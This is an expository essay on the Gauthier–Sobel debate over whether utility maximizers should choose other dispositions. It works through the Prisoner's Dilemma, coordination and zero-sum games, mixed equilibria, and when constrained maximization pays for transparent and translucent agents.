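# Interaction problems for utility maximizers: why choosing a disposition can fail to be utility-maximizing

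## What does it mean to choose a disposition, and why would a utility maximizer want to?

According to the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should always take the act with the highest expected utility. Utility measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This advice is hard to fault for someone acting alone, but other people act on their expectations about how an agent will choose. An agent whom others know to be a utility maximizer can therefore end up with less utility than an agent with a different disposition, or settled way of choosing across situations. The term "interaction problems" comes from J. Howard Sobel's *Interaction Problems for Utility Maximizers* (1975), a reply to the philosopher David Gauthier.

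David Hume described a case of this kind in the eighteenth century, and Gauthier retold it often. In the version in Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), one farmer's crop will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week after that. Both do better if they bring in the two harvests together than if each works alone. The late farmer is willing to help next week if he expects help in return. But if he helps, the early farmer will already have what she wanted by the time his crop ripens, and a week in his field would only leave her worse off. She is selling her farm and retiring to Florida, so neither next year's harvest nor her reputation gives her a reason to return the help, and she has no feelings about her neighbour. Both of them know all this, so the late farmer doesn't help, and each harvests alone. In Hume's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*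 (1997) reprints, the two lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

In Gauthier's story, the early farmer cannot get the late farmer's help by promising to return it. He is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will persuade him. To give one, she must believe that she will return his help, but she knows that when the time comes she will have sufficient reason not to.

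### The Prisoner's Dilemma

If the farmers had to decide at the same moment, they would be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, tried the game out on two colleagues in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and invites each to confess. Silence counts as cooperating with the other prisoner and confession as defecting. With the payoffs used from here on (Row's first, then Column's), the game looks like this:

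| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who exploits a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Joint cooperation gives each player 2, and joint defection gives each player 1. These numbers are utilities, so they already reflect everything a player cares about, including any concern for other people. As with temperature scales, the zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Row's 2 and Column's 2 do not show that the two are equally well off. The basic argument depends only on the order of the numbers, but their size matters once a player has to weigh them by probabilities.

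If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for Row whatever Column does, so game theorists say it dominates cooperation. The same holds for Column, so both defect. Joint defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. But it is suboptimal, meaning that another outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none. Here, joint cooperation is better for both. The other three outcomes are all optimal. Optimality in this sense doesn't require fairness, so they include the two lopsided outcomes, where any change would leave the player who has 3 worse off.

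Taking turns does not solve the problem. If the late farmer helps, the early farmer gets 2 for returning the help and 3 for keeping her week to herself, so she does not return it. If he does not help, she gets 0 for helping him and 1 for not helping, so she again keeps her week to herself. He can work this out in advance, so he expects 0 from helping and 1 from staying at home, and he stays at home.

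The argument also assumes that the players' acts are causally independent, so that nothing Row does influences what Column does. Sobel thought this could hold even if two equally rational players in a symmetrical situation were certain to act alike. A perfectly rational Row will not make a mistake, but he could, and if he did, Column would still do the reasonable thing, as he expects Row to do. Sobel therefore rejected the argument that, because each player will decide as the other does, they can only choose between 2 each and 1 each. Gauthier had used similar reasoning about a different game in 1974, and Sobel objected that, if it were good, it would dissolve the Prisoner's Dilemma as well. Some decision theorists still think that a strong enough correlation between the players makes cooperation rational, but Sobel's assumption is the usual one in this debate.

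### How a disposition works before anyone acts

In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) uses a story about a party to distinguish parametric from strategic choice. Jane wants to go to Ann's party, but only if Brian stays away. In the first version, Brian will be there unless his father needs him to deliver pizza. His attendance doesn't depend on what Jane does, so she estimates the chance of a pizza delivery and decides. This is parametric choice, in which the agent takes the behaviour of others as fixed. In the second version, which illustrates strategic choice, Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, so his choice depends on what he expects her to do, and hers depends on what she expects him to expect.

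The line between parametric and strategic choice is less clean than it looks in the story. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, pointed out that on Gauthier's wording the Prisoner's Dilemma is parametric for the maximizers it is supposed to trouble, because a maximizer who sees that defection dominates doesn't need to form any expectation about the other player. This is a fair point, and it helps to locate the strategic element in this game, which is what other people do because of the kind of chooser they take one to be.

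Call an agent a straightforward maximizer (Sobel says "straight maximizer") if in each choice she takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what she expects others to do. In the table, two such agents get 1 each where they could have had 2. Gauthier warned against concluding too quickly from this that they defeat themselves. Each loses through the other's choice and could not have done better by changing only her own; had she cooperated, she would have got 0. The table shows that maximizers do badly as a group, which may not matter to an individual maximizer. She can also look for outside help. Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign who punishes those who break agreements, and heavy enough penalties make defection the worse choice. But enforcement is expensive, and it works by changing the payoffs.

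Gauthier's own argument keeps the payoffs fixed and looks at the chooser's disposition. A maximizer does as well as he can in each situation he faces, but his way of choosing affects which situations he faces. Suppose the late farmer reads people perfectly and helps exactly those who will help him back. An early farmer who is a straightforward maximizer gets no help and ends up with 1, while one who is disposed to return help gets it, returns it and ends up with 2. Neither woman has acted when the late farmer decides, so the difference comes entirely from what he expects each to do. The woman who returns help does pass up a 3 that she could have had. The maximizer would have taken the 3, so the late farmer doesn't help her, and she can choose only between 1 and 0.

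Gauthier distinguished this argument from the familiar point that a good reputation brings benefits over time. His argument is meant to hold even for a person who knows she will face such a situation only once, provided her partner can tell what her disposition is.

How well others can tell is therefore crucial. A transparent agent has a disposition that others can read with certainty. Others read a translucent agent better than chance but imperfectly, and an opaque agent not at all. The farmers' payoffs show how much turns on this. Let the late farmer judge his neighbour correctly with probability *p*, whichever kind of person she is, and let him help if he thinks she will reciprocate. A woman who returns help gets 2 when he judges her rightly and 1 when he does not:

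2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when he sees through her and 3 when he is fooled:

1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

The disposition to return help does better than maximizing when 1 + *p* exceeds 3 − 2*p*, which happens when *p* is above two-thirds. If the agent is transparent (*p* = 1), returning help scores 2 and maximizing scores 1. If the agent is opaque and the neighbour can only guess (*p* = 1/2), returning help scores 1.5 and maximizing scores 2. Nobody thinks that people are fully transparent, but they often predict one another well, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that firms and countries could be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

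### Having, choosing and acting

Choosing a disposition means treating ways of choosing as options and picking among them by their expected consequences. A straightforward maximizer can do this without betraying her principles, because acquiring a disposition is an act with an expected utility like any other. If she is translucent enough and her neighbours are of the right sort, she may maximize her expected utility by ceasing to be a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier described this as an egoist's choice that turns the egoist into someone who does not always choose egoistically.

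It is harder to explain how anyone could choose a disposition. One can resolve to be a person who returns favours, but the resolution has to hold even when returning one would only make one worse off. Sobel remarked that Gauthier seemed at times to mean the choice literally and at other times to use it as a device for comparing conceptions of rationality. It is also unclear what the choice changes. A farmer who came to care about keeping her word for its own sake would also return the help, but she would still be a straightforward maximizer, with new preferences. In 1975 Sobel wondered whether Gauthier's alternative was anything more than ordinary maximization with extra value placed on keeping agreements, a question he called hard and probably not very important. The two do feel different to the farmer at harvest, because with new preferences she wants to help, whereas with only a new disposition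 she helps even though she would rather not.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether having a disposition increases an agent's utility, whether choosing to acquire it does, and whether acting on it is rational.

A disposition can be worth having but not worth acquiring. A farmer whose parents raised her to return favours benefits from the disposition without having to change. Her neighbour, who would have to change her character, must consider what the change would require of her, how other people would respond, and whether she would change in time. If she changes only after the farmer with the later harvest has decided not to help her, she gains nothing.

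The step from having a disposition to acting on it has been more disputed. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out Gauthier's mature position as two steps: it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards those who share it, and once one has it, it is rational to act that way. Derek Parfit argued in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that the second step does not follow, because a disposition can be in our interests, and it can be rational to cause ourselves to have it, while acting on it remains irrational. On that view, the early farmer does well to become someone who returns help, but acts irrationally when she returns it in her neighbour's field. Sobel held a similar view about preferences. If only people who do not want wealth ever got it, he thought, that would be a reason to try to stop wanting it, but it would not make the desire irrational, because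 a person might go on wanting wealth for what it is and what it makes possible, however long she thought about it.

Gauthier found this division unsatisfactory. If the early farmer's aim is for her life to go as well as possible, and she acts successfully on the reasons this aim gives her, she should be able to expect that it will. One could reply that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do in her position, just as a weak person can lift only so much. Gauthier answered that rationality does not limit a person in the way weakness does. A rational person chooses among the acts open to her, and returning the help is one of them. He concluded that if her reasons keep her from offering an assurance that she would gain by offering and honouring, she has the wrong account of her reasons.

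### Where the debate began

In about November 1965, Gauthier read a paper on the conflict between morality and self-interest at the University of California, Los Angeles. By the account in *The Incompleat Egoist*, Sobel took him aside afterwards, sketched a matrix and told him that he was talking about the Prisoner's Dilemma. Gauthier first concluded, in 1967, that considerations of advantage could never by themselves justify accepting a real disadvantage. He reversed himself in *Reason and Maximization* (1975), where he considered whether rational activity is the same as maximizing activity and proposed a constrained maximizer, who keeps certain agreements even when breaking them would be more advantageous. Gauthier and Sobel had read versions of the paper and of Sobel's comment on it in Toronto on 4 June 1974, at an institute sponsored by the Canadian Philosophical Association, and the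 *Canadian Journal of Philosophy* published both the following year.

Sobel accepted that maximizers have problems and added another kind of case in which they do badly. He then set out conditions under which they could escape these problems as surely and as easily as Gauthier's constrained maximizers. He refused to conclude that anything is wrong with maximizing just because maximizers might choose a different disposition.

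The farmers' case shows that being a known maximizer can fail to maximize utility, but adopting a different disposition can fail too. If an early farmer makes herself into someone who helps no matter what, and lets her neighbour see it, a maximizing neighbour has reason to stay at home and wait for her help. She then gets 0, when as a maximizer she would have had 1. A more guarded disposition avoids this problem. But Gauthier's agent chooses her disposition parametrically, taking the dispositions of others as fixed, and Sobel asked what happens if they depend on hers. Her neighbours may also be choosing dispositions, in response to the one she adopts.

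## In which interactions do known utility maximizers do badly?

The two farmers harvest alone because each can work out what the other will do. In his 1975 reply to Gauthier, Sobel added interactions in which each maximizer needs to know what the other will do but cannot work it out. In Sobel's sense, an interaction resolves for ideal maximizers if their reasoning leads each of them to a definite choice. Unlike the interactions he added, the Prisoner's Dilemma resolves, though both players would have preferred joint cooperation.

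### Perfect maximizers without secrets

Sobel's ideal maximizers belong to what he called a hyperrational community. Everyone in it maximizes expected utility and never makes a mistake, and nobody has relevant information that the others lack. Each player therefore knows the payoffs and how the others reason, and knows that they know the same about him. Sobel first set out these assumptions in detail in "The Need for Coercion" (1972). Gauthier assumed something similar in *Reason and Maximization*, where he considered only agents who rightly believe that everyone's expectations are correct.

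No real community is like this, but the idealization is useful because it rules out ignorance and error, which are often to blame when real people do badly together. If hyperrational agents still do badly, the explanation must lie in how maximizers choose or in the situation they face.

Perfect knowledge does not help utility maximizers in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it even removes a way out that real people seem to have. The philosopher David Braybrooke argued that maximizers who face a series of dilemmas could show one another that they are ready to reciprocate, and so build a practice of cooperation over time. In *Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemmas* (1976), Sobel replied that hyperrational maximizers cannot teach one another anything this way. Suppose Row cooperates today so that Column will expect him to cooperate tomorrow. Column already knows the payoffs and that Row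 is a perfect maximizer, and she deduces his choices from these facts. At most, she could learn from today's act how Row behaves in situations just like today's, and she doesn't need evidence for that. Row knows this too, so he has no reason to give anything up today. Sobel did not think it irrational to learn from the past, but he held that his agents never need to.

*The Success of Hyperrational Utility Maximizers in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1989), a reply to Sobel, accepts that such agents cannot learn from one another's example and proposes another way for them to cooperate. If mutual defection would be a disaster, as in Hobbes's state of nature, the players could follow Gregory Kavka's principle of doing whatever gives them the best chance of avoiding every disastrous outcome. The paper acknowledges that this does not cover dilemmas in which the losses would not be disastrous. The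 principle also replaces expected utility maximization with a different rule, so it is an odd way to show that utility maximizers succeed.

A series of interactions with no known end can have an equilibrium in which both players reciprocate, but it also has one in which both always defect. Having more than one equilibrium creates a separate problem.

### Several equilibria

The difficulty appears even when the players want the same thing. Weirich (2007), in *Initiating Coordination*, discusses a game known as Hi-Lo:

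| | Column chooses High | Column chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both players prefer to meet at High, and real people usually do. A hyperrational Row has to estimate the probability *q* that Column will choose High. His expected utility is 2*q* from High and 1 − *q* from Low, so he should choose High if *q* is above one-third. But Column is reasoning the same way about him. To estimate *q*, Row needs to know what she expects him to do, and that depends on the choice he is still trying to make. Knowing that both would be better off at High doesn't help, because it gives Row a reason to choose High only if Column is likely to choose it too. Habits and conventions don't help either, since hyperrational agents ignore them unless they change the utilities.

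If the two meeting points are equally good, as in the coordination game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, the players have no better outcome to aim at. J. L. Mackie observed that in practice one person happens to move first and the other adapts. Sobel agreed that people often manage this way, but argued that hyperrational maximizers "never just happen to move, they need reasons". Sometimes each player also has to move before seeing what the other does, so neither can adapt to the other.

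In 1974 Gauthier argued that both players would reach the better equilibrium. Sobel restated the argument for two people who would both do best if both tended a fire. Each knows this, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Because they know the same things and stand to gain in the same way, each can be sure that the other's decision will match his own. Each may then treat his decision as a joint decision, and the best joint decision is for both to tend the fire.

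Sobel answered, as he had for the Prisoner's Dilemma, that a parallel between two decisions gives neither player any influence over the other. He also noticed that Gauthier had used the argument in a game where each player has a weakly dominant strategy, one that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better. The Prisoner's Dilemma becomes such a game if a player who exploits a cooperator gets 2 instead of 3. Joint cooperation is then an equilibrium, but a player who defects does just as well if the other cooperates and avoids getting 0 if the other defects. This game differs from the ordinary dilemma only in what an exploiter gets, which supports Sobel's objection that the argument would dissolve the dilemma as well.

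Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, helped to locate the mistake by distinguishing two claims. Row can accept that if he is going to choose High, Column expects him to, because both are rational and both know it. It doesn't follow that if he were to choose High, Column would have expected it. Gibbard compared this to a case in which he has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the right total on a multiple-choice test. He is good at arithmetic, so he can reasonably think that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130. But it would be wishful thinking to mark $130 for that reason, since marking it would not make it the total.

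Gibbard turned the distinction into two tests for a strategy. On the standard test, a strategy is rational only if no alternative would do better against the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, High passes because it gets 2 against High, where Low would get 0. Low also passes because it gets 1 against Low, where High would get 0, so the test does not help the players choose. The faulty test compares what High gets against the best reply to High with what Low gets against the best reply to Low. High wins by 2 to 1, which is what the joint-decision argument was meant to show. But the faulty test works badly in a game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. If both followed the test, they would drive straight on and crash.

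Gauthier also became more cautious. In his 1983 lecture, he imagined two players who each show one side of a coin. Each player wins money if the other shows heads and loses the same amount if the other shows tails. Both do best if both show heads, but neither has any incentive to do so because his own choice doesn't affect his winnings. Gauthier therefore asked rational egoists to coordinate on a better equilibrium only where each of them stands to lose if they fail.

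Weirich thinks that rational agents can solve Hi-Lo, but not if they are hyperrational. On his account, Row can form an intention to choose High because of the good that having the intention will do. If Column foresees this intention, High becomes her best choice, which makes it Row's best choice too. A hyperrational Row can't form the intention, because it would make him more likely to choose High. By definition, a hyperrational agent makes an act more likely only if the act already maximizes utility, and High doesn't maximize Row's utility until Column expects him to choose it. For the same reason, a hyperrational Row can't take a pill that would make him choose High.

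Weirich's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the other player foresees the agent's intention, either because the agent has announced it or because the agent's character is known. Under this assumption, he shows that being unable to do anything but maximize utility can be a handicap even for players whose interests coincide completely. Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, concluded more broadly that defining rationality as maximizing expected utility becomes problematic whenever decisions are interactive.

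### A single equilibrium

Known utility maximizers can do badly even when there is only one equilibrium to choose. In the second version of Gauthier's party, Jane wants to go only if Brian stays away, and Brian wants to go only if Jane is there. Unless they randomize, the game has no equilibrium, because whatever they do, one of them would have done better to choose differently. They also cannot both maximize utility while having correct expectations about each other. If Jane goes, she must expect Brian to stay away because he wrongly expects her to stay away. Gauthier asked whether this makes egoism inconsistent, since it seems to require something that egoists cannot all do.

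The usual solution is to let the players randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's acts, and John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and acts has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. With the utilities that Gauthier supposed, Jane goes with probability 2/7 and Brian with probability 3/5. Brian's expected utility is then 5/14 whether he goes or stays, and Jane's is 2/5 whether she goes or stays, so neither can gain by changing strategy. They don't need to hide their strategies from each other, but they do need to hide the results of randomizing. If Brian knew that Jane's result was to go, he would go too. Gauthier concluded that the charge of inconsistency against egoism was not proven.

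Sobel had already argued in 1975 that an equilibrium of this kind may not be enough. His argument can be followed in a zero-sum game, in which Column loses whatever Row wins. The following payoffs to Row fit the probabilities and the value that Sobel gave:

| | Column chooses C1 | Column chooses C2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row chooses R1** | 1 | 3 |
| **Row chooses R2** | 3 | −1 |

In the only equilibrium, Row chooses R1 with probability 2/3 and R2 with probability 1/3, and Column mixes C1 and C2 in the same proportions. Row's mix gives him the same expected winnings whatever Column does:

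Against C1: (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(3) = 5/3

Against C2: (2/3)(3) + (1/3)(−1) = 5/3

Sobel's argument starts by supposing that the game resolves in this equilibrium. Column has all the relevant information, so she expects Row to use his equilibrium mix. She will lose 5/3 on average whatever she does, so she is indifferent between her strategies. Row knows this, and Sobel inferred that he will therefore regard her strategies as equally likely. R1 is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2 to him and R2 is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so he abandons the mix and chooses R1 for certain. But the game can resolve only in an equilibrium, and it has no other, so it does not resolve.

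If this argument works, it also undermines Gauthier's party example. Once Brian is indifferent, Jane regards him as equally likely to go or stay. Going is then worth 1/2 to her and staying 3/8, so she goes. Brian can work this out, so he goes too.

Sobel limited his claim to some games whose equilibrium mixes are uneven. It does not cover matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In that game's equilibrium, each player mixes heads and tails equally, and a player who thinks the other's moves equally likely has no reason to change that belief. Sobel also thought it likely that a game always resolves if its only equilibrium involves no mixing. He admitted that he could not explain how the players would reason their way to that equilibrium, and he withdrew an earlier suggestion that they could reach it by elimination when they have weakly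 dominant strategies.

It is doubtful that Column's indifference makes her two strategies equally likely. Row can't infer from her indifference which one she will use, and having no idea is different from thinking the odds are even. A defender of mixed equilibria can add that Row could not keep believing the odds are even. If he did, he would choose R1, and Column would foresee this and choose C1. The only estimate Row could keep, given that Column can foresee his reasoning, is two-thirds for C1 and one-third for C2, which is the equilibrium.

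Assigning equal odds also fits badly with Sobel's view that coordination games fail to resolve. If players in Hi-Lo thought each other's moves equally likely, High would be worth 1 and Low 1/2, so both would choose High. Sobel could reply that Row knows Column is indifferent in the zero-sum game, but doesn't yet know what she prefers in Hi-Lo. That difference is real, but it is weak support for treating the two games so differently. Rabinowicz (1992), in *Tortuous labyrinth*, allowed hyperrational players to use a principle of insufficient reason, treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours any of them. He still found that some games have no solution and others have more than one.

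Sobel's conclusion about the zero-sum game can hold even without equal odds. Suppose Row has the equilibrium estimate of what Column will do. R1, R2 and any mixture of them are then each worth 5/3 to him, so maximizing expected utility doesn't lead him to a definite choice. Gibbard calls such a strategy weakly self-ratifying, meaning that a player who knows he is adopting it will think no other strategy is better but others are just as good. The same reasoning extends the problem to matching pennies, where Sobel's own argument doesn't establish one.

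Gibbard suggested that the equilibrium might be better understood as a pair of beliefs, so that nobody has to randomize. Row can choose R1, provided that Column thinks it two-thirds likely that he will. This could happen if a correct theory of rationality allowed more than one choice, because Column could then know the theory and know that Row is rational without knowing what he will do. This seems a sensible way to think about real players, but it depends on Column not knowing which sort of Row she is facing, and nobody in a hyperrational community has private information of that sort. So Sobel seems to have been right about hyperrational players, although the equal-likelihood step was a poor way to reach that conclusion.

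Gibbard also had an example that suggests why players in such games can't have perfect mutual knowledge. In ampeh, which girls play in Ghana, two players clap and jump, and one tries to land on the foot that matches the other's while the other tries to avoid a match. Suppose two robots play it, each able to read the other's program but unable to randomize. If each could predict the other in time, one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one of them cannot predict the other, even though it can read the other's program. A more powerful program could predict both, but the same problem would arise if it played an equally powerful opponent.

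### Agreements that pay

Sobel thought straightforward maximizers could avoid their problems by making agreements, as long as keeping them maximized utility. A bare promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma leaves defection dominant, so a maximizer breaks it. But suppose both players place an extra value *k* on keeping an agreement to cooperate. If the other cooperates, keeping the agreement is worth 2 + *k* and breaking it is worth 3. If the other defects, keeping it is worth *k* and breaking it is worth 1. When *k* is above 1, keeping the agreement is better in both cases, so a straightforward maximizer keeps it. Like Hobbes's penalties, this extra value changes the payoffs, so strictly speaking the players are no longer in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

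The same extra value would solve Hi-Lo. If the players have agreed on High and the other player chooses it, High is worth 2 + *k* and Low is worth 0. If the other player chooses Low instead, High is worth *k* and Low is worth 1. Again, any *k* above 1 makes High the better choice whatever the other player does.

Even communication can be a problem for maximizers who don't value telling the truth for its own sake. Suppose two hyperrational maximizers need to push the same button, and one says, "I pushed red." David Lewis argued that they could know each other to be truthful, since nothing about being perfect maximizers rules this out. Sobel accepted that they could, but asked how they would come to know it. Valuing truth-telling for its own sake would explain it, and he questioned whether anything else would.

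Constrained maximizers have no obvious advantage here. Sobel noted that Gauthier's agents carry out an agreement only if all the parties expect everyone to do so, and he suspected they might end up waiting for one another.

The remedy is limited for both kinds of maximizer because people have to settle on an agreement before they can keep it. MacIntosh (1992), in *Buridan and the Circumstances of Justice*, argued that reason cannot guarantee that they will settle on one. If several agreements are equally good, choosing one is another coordination problem. The parties could toss a coin, but they must then agree on which coin to toss and who tosses it. They could appoint a sovereign to decide, but several candidates may be equally good. MacIntosh reports an example in which two people reach a narrow doorway and both say "After you," then both start forward, stop, and say "I'll go first."

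MacIntosh was attacking the claim that rational agents can always reach an agreement by reason alone. Gauthier had conceded part of MacIntosh's point in 1975, when he wrote that coordination among several best equilibria is "a matter of chance, not of reason". MacIntosh did not conclude that it is irrational to pick one of several equally good options. Somebody signing a cheque has no preference about the exact shape of every letter but still has to write each one somehow. However, two people's ways of picking may not match. Suppose that each accepts or rejects a proposal at random, with even chances. The chance that both accept is one in four, so the probability that they have agreed by round *n* is 1 − (3/4)^*n*. This is about 76 per cent after five rounds and 94 per cent after ten. In practice, people with a little time would very likely agree, but the probability never reaches 100 per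 cent.

Agreements don't help in the zero-sum game. Any outcome that is better for Row is worse for Column, so no agreement would benefit both.

### Does incompleteness count against maximization?

If some interactions do not resolve, then real people can face situations that are impossible for hyperrational maximizers, and straightforward maximization is in this sense incomplete. Gauthier argued in 1974 that every two-person interaction was possible for utility maximizers but that a certain three-person interaction was not, and he counted this incompleteness against maximization. Sobel rejected the two-person claim because of his own examples, but he was unsure about the three-person case. It had a single equilibrium with no mixing, and Gauthier's argument that maximizers could not settle there depended on the requirement that they never settle in one equilibrium when another is better for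 everyone involved. Sobel thought that only the joint-decision argument supported that requirement.

Sobel denied that the incompleteness of maximization shows anything wrong with it, mainly because constrained maximization is incomplete as well. Gauthier's constrained maximizers act as straightforward maximizers in the state of nature, where they have no agreements to keep. So any interaction that fails to resolve for straightforward maximizers there also fails to resolve for constrained maximizers. Constrained maximizers can get out of some of these situations when they are able to make agreements, but so can straightforward maximizers when keeping those agreements maximizes their utility.

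This is a good answer to Gauthier, who was recommending one kind of maximizer over the other. It is less effective against a critic who thinks a theory of rational choice should give every agent something to do in every situation, because that critic can reject both kinds. Weirich's agents, who can form an intention because of the good it does, suggest that a wider conception of rationality would leave fewer situations in which an agent has nothing rational to do. Whether maximizers' reasons for becoming a different kind of agent count against maximizing is a separate question, which would arise even if every interaction resolved.

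By 1983 Gauthier had stopped relying on incompleteness and based his case on the Prisoner's Dilemma, where maximizers easily reach a definite choice.

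## When does it pay to be a conditional cooperator?

In *Morals by agreement*, Gauthier (1986) recommended a kind of conditional cooperator whom he called a constrained maximizer. His definition has two clauses, one giving the terms on which she is willing to cooperate and the other the conditions under which she acts on that willingness.

Both clauses distinguish individual strategies, which settle what one person does, from joint strategies, which give everyone a part, as when hunters divide up the tasks of a hunt. A constrained maximizer is willing to act on a joint strategy if she would do at least as well with everyone following it as with everyone following individual strategies, and if she expects to get nearly as much from it as from a fair bargain. Gauthier's standard of fairness is minimax relative concession. Each party's relative concession is the fraction of her possible gain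 from cooperating that she gives up, and the fair outcome makes the largest of these fractions as small as possible.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma this standard makes little difference. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, points out that any adequate bargaining procedure would select mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, tossing a coin to decide who exploits whom would be no better, since it gives each player an expected payoff of only 1.5. The standard matters where people can cooperate in several ways that divide the gains differently. As Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, Gauthier thought it a mistake to accept just any terms that beat general non-cooperation. If other people know that someone will settle for 1.1 instead of 1, they have no reason to offer her more than 1.1.

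The clause about acting is the more unusual one. A constrained maximizer estimates how likely the others are to cooperate, and cooperates if she expects to get more by doing so than she would get if nobody cooperated. Suppose the other player will cooperate with probability *s*. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* to her and general non-cooperation is worth 1, so she cooperates when *s* is above one-half. Defecting would be worth 3*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*, which is always 1 more than cooperating, so a straightforward maximizer defects. At *s* = 0.6 the constrained maximizer cooperates and expects 1.2, although she could have expected 2.2 by defecting. When *s* is below one-half she defects, so that others can't exploit her.

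A constrained maximizer therefore differs from a maximizer who just takes a long view. In a series of dilemmas with a known last round, a far-sighted maximizer might cooperate for a while to keep the other player cooperating, but he would defect at the end. A constrained maximizer cooperates in the last round too, if she expects her partner to.

Sobel's suspicion that constrained maximizers might end up waiting for one another points to a gap in this definition. When two of them meet and recognize each other, each knows only that the other will cooperate if she expects cooperation, and Mintoff notes that this gives neither a reason to expect it. One could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer, but nobody could apply that definition without already knowing what a constrained maximizer is. Mintoff discusses Richmond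 Campbell's proposal for avoiding this circularity, which is that constrained maximizers could look for some other property in their partners, such as being ready to return cooperation when the other player has moved first. The early farmer who returns her neighbour's help has this property, and a straightforward maximizer lacks it. But someone might return help she has already received and still defect when both players have to act at once. Gauthier assumes in his calculations that constrained maximizers who recognize one another do cooperate.

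### Two arguments about transparent agents

Gauthier's opponent in the book is the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who is glad to make agreements but sees no reason to keep one when breaking it pays better. Gauthier set out an argument on the Foole's side before giving his own. It compares what the two dispositions bring if the other player will cooperate with probability *s*. A straightforward maximizer exploits a cooperator and defects against a defector:

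3*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s*

A constrained maximizer cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector:

2*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 + *s*

The maximizer does better whenever there is any chance of cooperation, so it seems best to be a maximizer.

The mistake is to use the same *s* in both lines. Constrained maximizers cooperate only with people they expect to cooperate, so the chance that they will cooperate with someone depends on what they take her to be. If she is transparent, they cooperate with her only if she is one of them. Gauthier's own argument therefore starts from the probability *r* that the other player is a constrained maximizer. A transparent straightforward maximizer meets with defection from everybody and gets 1, however large *r* is. A transparent constrained maximizer gets 2 from her own kind and 1 from the rest:

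2*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + *r*

This is more than 1 unless *r* is zero, in which case the two dispositions do equally well.

The argument is sound within its scope, but it depends on strong assumptions. Mintoff observes that it compares only two dispositions, so it can't show that constrained maximization is better than every alternative. It also treats *r* as fixed, which Sobel questions, and assumes everyone is transparent.

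### Agents whom others can partly read

Gauthier's more realistic argument is about translucent agents. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers, the rest are straightforward maximizers, and people meet at random. When two constrained maximizers meet, there is a probability *p* that they recognize each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, there is a probability *q* that she mistakes him for a constrained maximizer while he reads her correctly and exploits her. In a simple Prisoner's Dilemma he would defect whatever he thought of her, so only her mistake matters. In all other meetings both players defect and get 1.

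A constrained maximizer can therefore count on 1, with two adjustments. She gains 1 if she meets another constrained maximizer and they recognize each other, which has probability *rp*. She loses 1 if a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q*. She expects:

1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

A straightforward maximizer also starts from 1, and he gains 2 whenever he exploits someone. This has probability *rq*, so he expects:

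1 + 2*rq*

Constraint pays if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, or:

*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*

Gauthier stated the condition for any Prisoner's Dilemma, using a scale on which exploiting someone is worth 1 and being the victim is worth 0. Joint cooperation is worth *u*″ on this scale and joint defection *u*′. In his version, which Esmaeili reproduces, *p*/*q* has to be greater than:

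(1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/[*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

Dividing the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 by 3 puts them on this scale, with *u*″ = 2/3 and *u*′ = 1/3. The expression then becomes 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*, which equals (1 + *r*)/*r*. The 2 is the ratio of what a player gains by exploiting someone (3 instead of 1) to what she gains by cooperating (2 instead of 1). Mutual recognition has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation, even if almost everyone else is a constrained maximizer.

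Suppose that constrained maximizers are fairly good at reading people, with *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, so that *p*/*q* is 4. What they can expect then depends on how many of them there are:

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | A constrained maximizer expects | A straightforward maximizer expects | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 3 |
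| 0.9 | 1.70 | 1.36 | 2.1 |

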